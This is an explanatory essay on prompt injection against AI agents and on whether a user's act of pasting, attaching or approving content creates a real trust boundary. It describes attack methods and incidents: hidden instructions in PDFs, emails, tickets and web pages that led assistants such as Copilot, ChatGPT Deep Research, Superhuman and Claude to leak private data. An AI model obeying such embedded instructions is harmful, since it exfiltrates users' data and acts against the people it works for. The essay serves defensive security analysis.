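# The user as gatekeeper of what an AI agent reads

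## Prompt injection and the idea of a human gate

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into material the model will later work on, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions as though its user had given them. The damage can be greatest with agents, which are models that can use tools to send mail, edit files, browse or take other actions.

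Some AI products try to keep hostile text away from the model with a human gate, which lets outside content reach the model only after the user pastes, attaches, selects or approves it. In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component and must be checked. It is an open question whether a user's click or paste amounts to such a check.

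### One stream of text

A model's context is all the text, images and files it receives when it produces its next output. It usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, and any documents or search results the software has added.

An office worker has an agent that can read and send mail from the worker's account. A supplier sends a PDF with new prices, and the worker asks the agent for a summary. The PDF also contains a hidden instruction to find contracts in the mailbox and send them to an outside address. The software that reads the PDF extracts this instruction along with the prices, so the agent's context now holds the worker's request, the price list and the hidden instruction, all in ordinary language.

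Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the input so that the database can never run the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains why language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection has. OpenAI also wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

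Developers wrap each part of a model's context in tags for its role, such as user message or tool output, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a passage largely by how it sounds. They trained classifiers to identify the role of text from a model's internal activity, using identical text in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. In a case study, they put a whole conversation inside user tags. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and 2% to user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The sentence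 in the supplier's PDF is therefore more likely to work if it sounds like something the worker would type.

The supplier case is an indirect prompt injection, which *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines as one where the instructions are in outside content that the system takes in during normal operation. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes confusion over who gave an order from the manipulation of judgment, in which the content only steers the model's reasoning. For example, a PDF with slanted claims about a rival supplier could bias a recommendation without containing any instructions.

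Criminals already send mail that resembles the example. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email, found by the security company Barracuda, that contained hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add a false urgent task to change the vendor's payment details. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. They went mostly to financial controllers and carried invisible instructions for email agents.

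### EchoLeak and the attacks that need a click

Unlike the worker in the example, who chose the file, the victim of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot did not choose what Copilot read. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding what looks relevant to the context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) showed that one email from any outside sender was enough to exploit this. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot's search then added it to the context alongside internal material. Following the email's instructions, Copilot wrote confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out with the request.

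Ravia's team at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both made it public on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by attacks using the flaw.

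EchoLeak is a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim does not have to do anything with the malicious content. The label can mislead, because the employee did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the victim occasionally asks Copilot for something during normal work. But the employee never had to open, select or mention the email. Ravia contrasts this with earlier attacks, in which the user explicitly pointed a chatbot at a malicious source.

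A human gate would restore that requirement. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and include outside content only when the user explicitly asks for it. Under that rule, a question about last year's contracts would never bring in an unread email from a stranger. They worked from published accounts of EchoLeak and ran no experiments, so their case for the rule rests on reasoning alone, and their table of which defences would have stopped the attack reflects their expert judgment.

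Attackers can adapt by getting the user to perform the act they need, which in a one-click attack is a single click on the malicious content. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's Copilot site with a prompt written into the web address. One click opened the consumer version of Copilot and ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a related attack on the business version, which could expose emails, meeting details and company files. Microsoft has fixed both flaws. SearchLeak scored 6.5 for severity, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributed to the required click. But the click was not much of an obstacle, since the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address. The link also put the attacker's words where the user's own message belongs, a more trusted position than that of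 the EchoLeak email.

### The acts that open the gate

A human gate is a design in which outside content enters the agent's context only through a deliberate act by the user. Several different acts qualify, and they vary in how much content they let in and how much of it the user has had a chance to see.

| Act of the user | What enters the context | What the person has usually seen |
|---|---|---|
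| Typing | The user's own words | All of it |
| Pasting | A passage from elsewhere | The visible text, if they read it |
| Attaching a file | Everything that software can extract from the file | Some or all of the visible pages |
| Sharing a browser tab | The page's content, including parts off screen | The part on screen |
| Following a link that fills in a prompt | Words chosen by whoever made the link | Often nothing before the prompt runs |
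| Approving a fetch | A page that the agent has asked to open | The address |
| Connecting an account | What the account holds now and what others send to it later | Little of the old content, none of the new |
| Trusting a folder | Any file in the folder that the agent opens | A few of the files |

The list includes typing as the baseline. People can type out a stranger's words too, but they can hardly do so without reading them.

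Connecting an account stretches the definition furthest. A user who links a mailbox to an agent makes one deliberate choice, and from then on anyone who knows the address can put text within the agent's reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the ShadowLeak attack, which relied on this. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long searches, in accounts where the user had connected Gmail. The attacker sent an email with visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's site. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, about two months after it was reported, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of the attack email, which worked in 50% of tests where the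 user asked for deep research on the day's mail.

EchoLeak arguably passed a human gate when someone turned on Copilot and gave it access to the mailbox. A gate meant to stop such attacks has to apply to individual emails and files, because permission for a whole account is given before the malicious message exists.

### Admitting content and approving actions

People often use "human in the loop" both for deciding what an agent reads and for approving what it does, which are separate controls. In the supplier example, the worker exercises the first by attaching the PDF. The second would apply later, if the agent stopped to ask whether it could send three contracts to an unfamiliar address.

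This division fits two terms that OpenAI uses from security engineering. An attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The PDF is the source and the tool for sending mail is the sink. A human gate controls sources, while OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, works at the sink. When the software detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

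Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A gate on reading reduces exposure to malicious text, while a confirmation before sending can stop data from getting out. Either could have protected the worker, and one can still work if the other fails.

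David C argues that designers should rely on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and not just try to stop malicious content from reaching the model, because a model is "inherently confusable". This is a serious objection to treating the human gate as the main defence, but controls on actions also have a gap. In the invoice email that Barracuda described, the AI only had to write a misleading summary, and an employee would then have changed the payment details by hand. The agent never calls a tool in such a case, so no approval prompt appears. Only a control on what the agent reads, or a check on the payment itself, could catch the attack.

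When an agent asks to open a web page and the user agrees, they both approve an action and let the agent read whatever the page contains.

### Labels as the alternative

Software can also track where each piece of input came from, without asking anyone, by attaching a machine-made record called a provenance label. The worker's mail system already has a record that the PDF arrived from outside the company, and it could pass that information along with the file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two uses for such information. Some defences mark untrusted content so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions inside. Others, such as a system named FIDES, label content by trust and confidentiality, and separate software checks the labels against a policy at each tool call. A label that specifies how far data may influence actions is called an integrity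 label. Marks that only the model interprets are weaker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. A record of origin also doesn't distinguish an honest supplier's file from a poisoned one, since both come from outside, though a person might be able to, at least in principle.

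### Three tests for the gate

Whether a human gate works as a trust boundary depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Does the gate reduce what attackers can reach?
2. Does the person detect bad content?
3. Does passing the gate change how far the system trusts the content?

A human gate can limit which attacks reach the agent even if the person inspects nothing. Without the gate, an attacker could email any employee and wait for the agent to read the message. With it, the attacker must also get that employee to select the message for the agent. This benefit shrinks as the user gives the agent broader access, and very little remains once the user connects a mailbox.

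A person can detect an injected instruction only if they can see what the model will receive, and with files that is often impossible. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the file's text layer, which software reads separately from the image of the page, also held a sixth problem and several other requests. Both assistants solved the sixth problem but did not visibly comply with the other hidden requests. Claude's answer sheet noted that the problem was missing from the printed page. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the test does not establish a failure rate, but it does show that a careful reader of the page could have missed the addition and approved the file.

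The question about trust is the easiest to overlook, because the worker who pastes the supplier's text into a chat knows where the paste ends, but the model usually receives the whole message as one block. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and types a casual remark on the line below it. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Markers around the paste significantly reduced the error in 19 models, and in Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 19.0% to 2.0%. The study had no attacker, and the error is the reverse of prompt injection, since the models mistook the user's words for part of the document. Still, both errors become possible when the model isn't told where the document begins and ends. Some software has begun to mark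 pastes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has marked longer ones in its VS Code chat box since September 2026.

Sometimes the user wants the content to carry authority. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe, which it treats as authorising the recipe's steps within that task. A worker who asks for a summary of a PDF gives its contents no such authority, while one who writes "fill in the supplier's form as it asks" gives the form a little. The worker attaches the file in the same way each time. If the system treats the attachment itself as endorsement (the technical term for raising data from untrusted to trusted), the hidden sentence can make the agent send mail with the worker's authority.

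## How current products let users decide what an agent reads

When the worker attaches the supplier's PDF, the software determines how much of the file reaches the model. Browsers with built-in agents do the same with web pages. A user who asks for a summary of one page may also give the agent advertisements, hidden text or the contents of other open tabs, depending on the browser.

### What a browser agent reads besides the page

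Many web pages contain frames, areas that show content from another website, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Browsers separate a frame from the page around it with the same-origin policy, which stops pages from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing pages from another. A user can therefore have a malicious site open beside their bank's without the malicious site learning their balance. An agent that can read both sites and type into them could copy the balance from the bank's site into the malicious one.

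In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browser agents in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages, asked each agent questions and inferred from the answers what it had read. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser with and without Agent Mode, which lets the agent operate pages itself.

| Agent | Frames from other sites | Tabs from other sites | Hidden page elements | Types into pages when asked |
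|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | After a switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

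Firefox was the most restrictive product, giving its agent a page only when the user clicked "Summarize page". The button put the page's main text, without any frames, into a prompt that the user could read in the chat. Most of the other products did not show users what the model received. All the agents read text scrolled out of sight, and two, Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode, could read a password that the screen showed only as dots.

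The tests could not always show whether an agent had no access to something or had been trained to refuse. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to persuade a model to drop a refusal, but cannot make it read text that the browser never sent.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete attack in Atlas's Agent Mode, in which a malicious page got the agent to copy the content of a frame from another site into a form that sent it to the attacker. A frame could also steal from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents the access such an attack needs, but the simple injections in the tests failed there. The researchers did not try sophisticated ones, so the study shows what each product lets its agent read, not how often attacks would succeed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later built a benchmark for such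 leaks in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* and found that existing browsers frequently broke the same-origin policy, even with no attacker involved.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google had already published a design meant to limit this problem. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Agent Origin Sets, which restrict the agent to sites related to its task and to data the user has chosen to share. Suppose a user asks the agent to take the ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online grocer. The design works as follows:

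1. The planner, which is the model that reads pages and decides what to do next, proposes the sites it needs.
2. A separate gating function decides whether each site is relevant to the task. It does not see any web content, so text on the recipe page cannot address it directly.
3. The recipe site becomes a read-only origin, from which the agent may take content. The grocer becomes a read-writable origin, where the agent may also click and type.
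4. The browser withholds content from every other origin. If the recipe page contains an advertisement from an unlisted site, the model never receives it.
5. Information that the agent has read can go only to the read-writable origins.

If the planner later tries to visit a new site, another model checks whether the site is relevant before Chrome opens it. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public address, because a made-up address could contain private data.

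The user can share more pages with the agent, and the planner can use them as context. But a shared page cannot add new origins to the list of sites the agent can reach unless the gating function approves them. In this design, sharing a page lets the agent read it but does not raise trust in it.

The separation has limits because the planner still reads the shared page, and Parker calls a model in that position "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection". A hostile page could bias a summary or cause the agent to misuse a site already on the list. It could also lead the planner to propose a site that looks relevant, and the gating function would have to evaluate that proposal without access to the text that prompted it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google has not explained how it determines relevance or how well that judgment withstands malicious input.

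The first release was also simpler than the design. Parker writes that it tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate list of sites that the agent could read but not change. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In the same weeks, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini read frames from other origins, which is consistent with this partial version. More recently, Berschadski, a Google product director, describes limiting the agent to relevant origins in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) but does not mention a read-only set. It is unclear whether the read-only set has shipped.

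Chrome's agent also needs the user's confirmation before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical portals, and before it signs in with a saved password. It is meant to pause before it makes a purchase or sends a message. Most of these prompts concern actions, but the one for sensitive sites also controls what the agent reads.

### Checks on web addresses

Some prompts that seem to be about the safety of a page are really about the safety of its address. An agent can leak data through an address it opens, as happened with the image in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check against this. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open an address, the software looks for an exact match in that record. If there is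 a match, the page loads automatically, because the address existed independently of the conversation and so probably does not contain the user's data. If there is no match, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may share information from the conversation and opens it only if the user chooses to.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and rejected it as insufficient. Many reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

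OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A public page with a hidden injection would load without a warning. A harmless private link from a colleague might trigger one because the crawler has never visited it. Users who respond to the warning are therefore deciding whether to risk a leak, not approving the page's content.

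The check is incomplete even as protection against leaks. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker can prepare many ordinary public pages and have the agent reveal information through which ones it visits. OpenAI's technical paper also acknowledges this. As Embrace The Red understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of the session.

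Anthropic uses a related rule in the tool that lets Claude fetch web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, in results from the developer's own tools, or in earlier search and fetch results. It cannot open an address it has composed itself. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

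The rule depends on the assumption that an address in a user's message came from the user. Willison objected in September 2025 that many applications insert untrusted text into those messages. Pasting text creates the same problem. If the worker pastes in the supplier's terms and conditions, every link in them counts as coming from the user, including any the worker did not notice.

Links inside fetched pages caused a separate problem in the Claude chat app. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul built a site that led Claude through a sequence of links, where each link Claude chose revealed a little more about the user. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the fetch tool from following links found in fetched pages. It paid no reward and told Paul it had already identified the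 problem internally.

### Who chooses the text and who writes it

Many AI products reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which each service runs a server that the AI application can connect to. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) divides what a server can offer according to who controls its use:

- **Prompts** are user-controlled. They are prepared instructions that a user picks, for example from a menu.
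- **Resources** are application-controlled. They are data, such as the contents of a file, that the application attaches.
- **Tools** are model-controlled. They are functions that the model can call, for example to change a file or query a database.

The Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026) explains that "user-controlled" refers to who decides when to use a prompt, "not who authors its content". The server writes the content, can change its list of prompts over time, and can give its text the role of a user message. A user who chooses "Request Code Review" from a menu may therefore give the model a stranger's words as if they were the user's own, much as the Reprompt link did.

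Developers have even more freedom with resources. An early version of the Model Context Protocol, from November 2024, allowed several approaches. The user could select resources from a list, search for them, or leave the application to include them automatically, based on fixed rules or the model's choice. Two products can therefore both follow the standard even if only one has the user choose what the agent reads.

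The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it does not prescribe an interface for this. It also recommends showing the user what the tool will send to the server, to prevent accidental leaks of private data. It recommends that the application validate the tool's results before passing them to the model, so software rather than the user checks the incoming text.

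OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* goes further and tells developers to keep approvals on for every operation with an MCP tool, "including reads and writes". Users would then have to approve each item a tool fetches, but they would do so before the content arrives, so they could judge only the request. For example, a prompt to read support ticket 4,812 would not reveal that a stranger had written instructions in the ticket. The value of such approvals also depends on how carefully people make them, which experiments have measured.

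### Permissions that stay open

Connecting a mailbox, as in the ShadowLeak case, gives the agent standing permission to read whatever arrives later. Installing a server or trusting a folder also grants access to later content. So does installing a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them, if the publisher can update it later.

Programming agents rely heavily on trusted folders. A software project can include configuration files that start programs, widen the agent's permissions or rewrite its instructions. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* examined how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI handle these files. When the user opens an unfamiliar folder, the agent asks whether they trust it. The configuration files take effect if the user accepts, but otherwise the agent usually falls back to a limited read-only mode or does not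 work as expected, which gives people a reason to accept. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* compares the prompt to the one in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and says it is meant to make developers explicitly acknowledge the risk.

The agent asks the user to approve a folder only once, and the files in it can change afterward. Security engineers call this pattern time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks something and later uses it without checking again. A developer might inspect every file on Monday and receive a poisoned one from a collaborator on Thursday. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code generally skipped even the initial trust verification in non-interactive mode, which developers use for automated jobs with nobody present to answer.

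Mailboxes have the same weakness, and outsiders can reach them more easily. In a case Willison recorded in January 2026, a user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent mail. One hostile message led the assistant to send the content of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw.

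A standing grant can also obscure where text came from. Companies often connect their customer support system to the one where developers track their work, so an email from outside automatically becomes an internal ticket. Zenity Labs, a security company, showed that such a ticket could carry hidden instructions for Cursor, an AI code editor, to find a secret access token and send it out. Cursor encountered the instructions when a developer asked it to look at the ticket. The developer selected the ticket, so the design had a human gate of a kind, but the stranger's email had entered a company system before the developer saw it.

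Cursor called this "a known issue" and advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to use only servers with trusted content. Willison objected that attackers have too many ways to get text into such places. Users who review a server can learn what the software does, but they cannot check tickets that customers have not yet written.

A page that the user lets an agent read once can affect later chats if the product remembers it. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas, Gemini and Comet used information from earlier chats when the user was on a different site. The tests used harmless facts about a fictional Alice's favourite animals, but the researchers warn that a false phone number from a fake bank site could resurface in the same way long after the user had closed the page, which would not require a prompt injection.

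### What vendors count as a vulnerability

Vendors' rules for security reports show how much protection they think the user's act provides. One approach is to rate a flaw as less severe if it needs the user to act. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on their behalf, without any interaction from the user. But Microsoft has also given an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to a flaw that does need the user's help. *CVE-2025-62453 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* concerns an attacker who places a malicious file in a software project and waits for someone to ask Copilot to review it.

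Google has similarly offered smaller rewards for flaws in ordinary software that need more user interaction. A March 2025 version of its *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $10,000 for one type of script injection that needs minimal user interaction and $5,000 if it needs several interactions. Google's reward rules for prompt injection vary by product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company's general AI programme excludes prompt injections. TechRepublic's *Google Chrome’s New AI Security Aims to Stop Hackers Cold* reports that Chrome's programme does pay for indirect injections that cause unauthorised actions, data theft or a security bypass. For Antigravity, its AI code editor, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues it was working to fix, which made reports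 of them ineligible for rewards. An exclusion from a reward programme therefore does not prove that a vendor considers the behaviour safe.

Anthropic's policy on folder trust gives the user's decision much more weight, because the same behaviour can count as a flaw before the user accepts the trust prompt and as intended afterwards. Anthropic fixed a bug that let a project run code before the user had accepted the prompt, according to the advisory reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536*. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* reported a malicious change to a project that the user had already trusted, and Anthropic answered that the behaviour was "working as designed". Anthropic considers trust in a folder to cover its configuration files and anything the user later brings into it, including other branches (parallel versions of the project). It pointed out that VS Code follows the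 same model and does not ask again when new content arrives.

Adversa AI received a similar answer to a separate report. Its researchers do not dispute where Anthropic has drawn the boundary, but they object that users cannot give informed consent because the prompt in recent versions does not explain what they are agreeing to. The VS Code precedent does not resolve this objection, since developers can be familiar with the rule without understanding its consequences.

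Anthropic could reasonably reply that asking users again after every change would produce a stream of prompts, the kind of friction OpenAI warns against. The software could instead keep a record of the files that can start programs or alter permissions, and ask again only when one of them changes. That would catch changes made to those files between approval and use, but not instructions hidden in ordinary files that the agent reads.

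Vendors also disagree about how complete an attack must be before they act on it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven vendors. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent replies the researchers called thoughtful, while OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection. The researchers argue that vendors should not wait for one, because once an agent can move data between sites, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection, and new injections appear regularly.

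At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs presented attacks that hijacked five browser agents through hidden instructions on web pages. Callahan reports in Forkast that the victims did nothing except visit a compromised page, and that some vendors declined to issue a fix. Zenity calls these attacks zero-click. Under a strict reading of the human gate, however, the user decided to let the page in by opening it.

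## What a user's choice can and cannot guarantee in theory

Operating systems have long treated some choices as permission. A person who picks a photo in an app's file dialog does not usually have to confirm that the app may read it, because picking the photo already gave permission. This practice provides the best theoretical argument for a human gate, and it helps with a problem that agents share with much older programs.

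### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

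Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until the engineers added the new permission. The problem was that the compiler acted with two kinds of authority, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

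Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise whoever holds them to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output file. Customers could not supply one for the billing file because they would not have it, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

The worker's agent is a confused deputy in much the same way. It has the worker's authority to read and send mail, and it also takes in text from the supplier. If it follows the hidden instruction and sends the contracts, the mail server receives a valid request from the worker's account, as Tymshare's operating system received a valid request from the compiler.

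### Choosing something as permission to use it

*Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) applies the same idea to user interfaces and contrasts two approaches. In security by admonition, the software warns users or asks them to confirm an action. In security by designation, the user's ordinary action both gives the command and grants the authority to carry it out. For example, someone who attaches a file to an email does not also have to give the recipient permission to read it.

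Yee prefers designation wherever it is feasible. Users know why a program needs access when they start the action themselves, but they may not when the program prompts them. Frequent prompts also train people to dismiss them. Yee proposes that programs start without access to the user's files. When the user picks a file, the dialog would give the program a handle, a reference that works only for that file. The user would notice no difference, but the program could open only the files the user had picked.

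Yee suggests a similar handle for email, which would let a program send messages only to an address the user had selected. This would help the worker more than a gate on reading would. If the worker had chosen only the supplier as a recipient, the agent could not send contracts to any other address, whatever the PDF contained. It could still send them to the supplier, so the protection would fail if the supplier were the attacker.

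Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, built designation into a research operating system. Apps in this system have no access to the camera, clipboard, location or user's documents by default. An app that needs access leaves space in its window for an access control gadget, such as a camera button, which a separate trusted program controls. The process works as follows:

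1. The kernel, the core of the operating system, activates the gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. An app therefore cannot cover the button with a false label or make it appear just as the user is about to click.
2. The kernel accepts input only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, so an app cannot fake the click.
3. The kernel identifies which app should receive access. By default, only the outermost app can contain gadgets, so an advertisement inside a news app cannot pass off its own button as the news app's.
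4. The trusted program grants the access that the click implies. For one-time access, it hands over a single item, such as one photo.

The researchers tested the idea against 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Most involved problems such as memory errors, but 70 concerned access to the user's own resources. By their analysis, the design would eliminate 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. They also examined 100 popular Android apps and concluded that only five needed permanent access to a resource. The other 95 could work with access tied to the user's actions, a schedule or a similar arrangement.

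The design also matched what many people already expected. In a survey of 139 people, over 40% wrongly believed that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted, which was the most common answer.

These results support part of the case for letting the user choose what an agent reads. Attaching one file gives an agent access to much less than connecting a mailbox does, and it adds no prompt for the user to dismiss. A trusted file picker can also ensure that the user made the choice and that the agent receives only the chosen file.

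But the evaluation also included vulnerabilities in which content the user moved between apps, such as pasted text containing a script, attacked the app that received it. Roesner and colleagues found that their design would stop none of the six in Chrome and one of the two in Firefox. They had expected this, since they had excluded malicious content from the threats they set out to address and called it "a separate research problem". Prompt injection is an attack through malicious content, so the design's strongest results do not carry over to it.

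### Reading a file and obeying it

By attaching the PDF, the worker shows that they want the agent to read it, but not that its contents should direct the agent. A capability does not capture this difference because it controls who can open a file, but not how the file's contents may influence the program that opens it.

The gap mattered less for Hardy's compiler because a compiler translates a customer's source code without carrying out its instructions. A model may follow instructions in any text it reads, so a user who lets an agent read a file can also be letting the file's author direct the agent.

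Yee describes a similar problem with email worms. On Windows and Mac computers, double-clicking could either open a document or launch a program. Documents were usually harmless, but a program received full access to the user's account. People who only wanted to read an attachment could therefore hand control of their computer to a worm. They had chosen the right file, but the system gave them no way to say whether they wanted to view it or run it.

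Yee rejected asking for confirmation every time. Yee suggested instead that double-clicking a program launch it only from the Applications folder, where Mac users already put software they wanted to install. Anywhere else, double-clicking would only display the file. Yee acknowledged that this distinction was blunt, since any program the user installed would still run with full access.

An AI product could offer a similar choice, with one button for "use this as information" and another for "follow these instructions". The worker would use the first for the supplier's price list and perhaps the second for a colleague's checklist. This would record what the worker wanted, but the model would still receive both kinds of text in one stream. The software would need to preserve the worker's choice throughout everything the agent did afterwards.

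### Integrity labels and endorsement

Integrity labels follow a tradition that began with Biba's work in the 1970s, which treated protecting data from corruption as a counterpart to protecting secrets. In the simplest version, every piece of data is labeled either trusted or untrusted. Trusted data may influence anything, but untrusted data may not influence trusted data or decisions.

When a program combines data, the result takes the lowest integrity label among its inputs. A summary based on the worker's trusted request and the supplier's untrusted PDF is therefore untrusted. The rule also covers indirect influence, so if an untrusted value determines whether a step runs, the results of that step are untrusted even if it copies only trusted data.

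There are several ways to apply such labels to a program that reads:

- Under a strict policy, a trusted program may not read untrusted data at all. The agent could not open the PDF.
- Under a low-water-mark policy, the program may read the data, but its own label then falls to match. The agent could summarise the PDF but could no longer change anything trusted.
- Under a ring policy, the program may read anything and keep its label, but it has to check untrusted data itself.

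The low-water-mark policy suits the supplier example but is awkward over a long session. The program's label can only fall, so an agent that read one web page would remain untrusted until someone restarted it. An agent that keeps all its powers after reading an attachment is closer to the ring policy, which depends on the program's ability to check what it reads. As David C's argument about SQL injection implies, language models are poorly suited to checking their own input.

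In security research, noninterference means the complete absence of forbidden influence. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, call it too restrictive for most real systems. For example, the worker wants the supplier's prices to affect an order. Systems therefore use endorsement to let selected outside data influence trusted decisions.

Endorsing a value means making the strong claim that its content does not matter to the real security policy, even though an attacker may affect it (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*). In their example, the game Battleship, a player's opponent chooses which square to fire at, and the program then reveals whether a ship is there. The program can endorse the opponent's move because every legal move is acceptable.

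Few documents meet this standard. The worker's software might endorse a delivery date that the supplier picked from five options, since any of the five would be fine. But it could not reasonably endorse the whole PDF, which could contain any text, including an instruction to send out the contracts.

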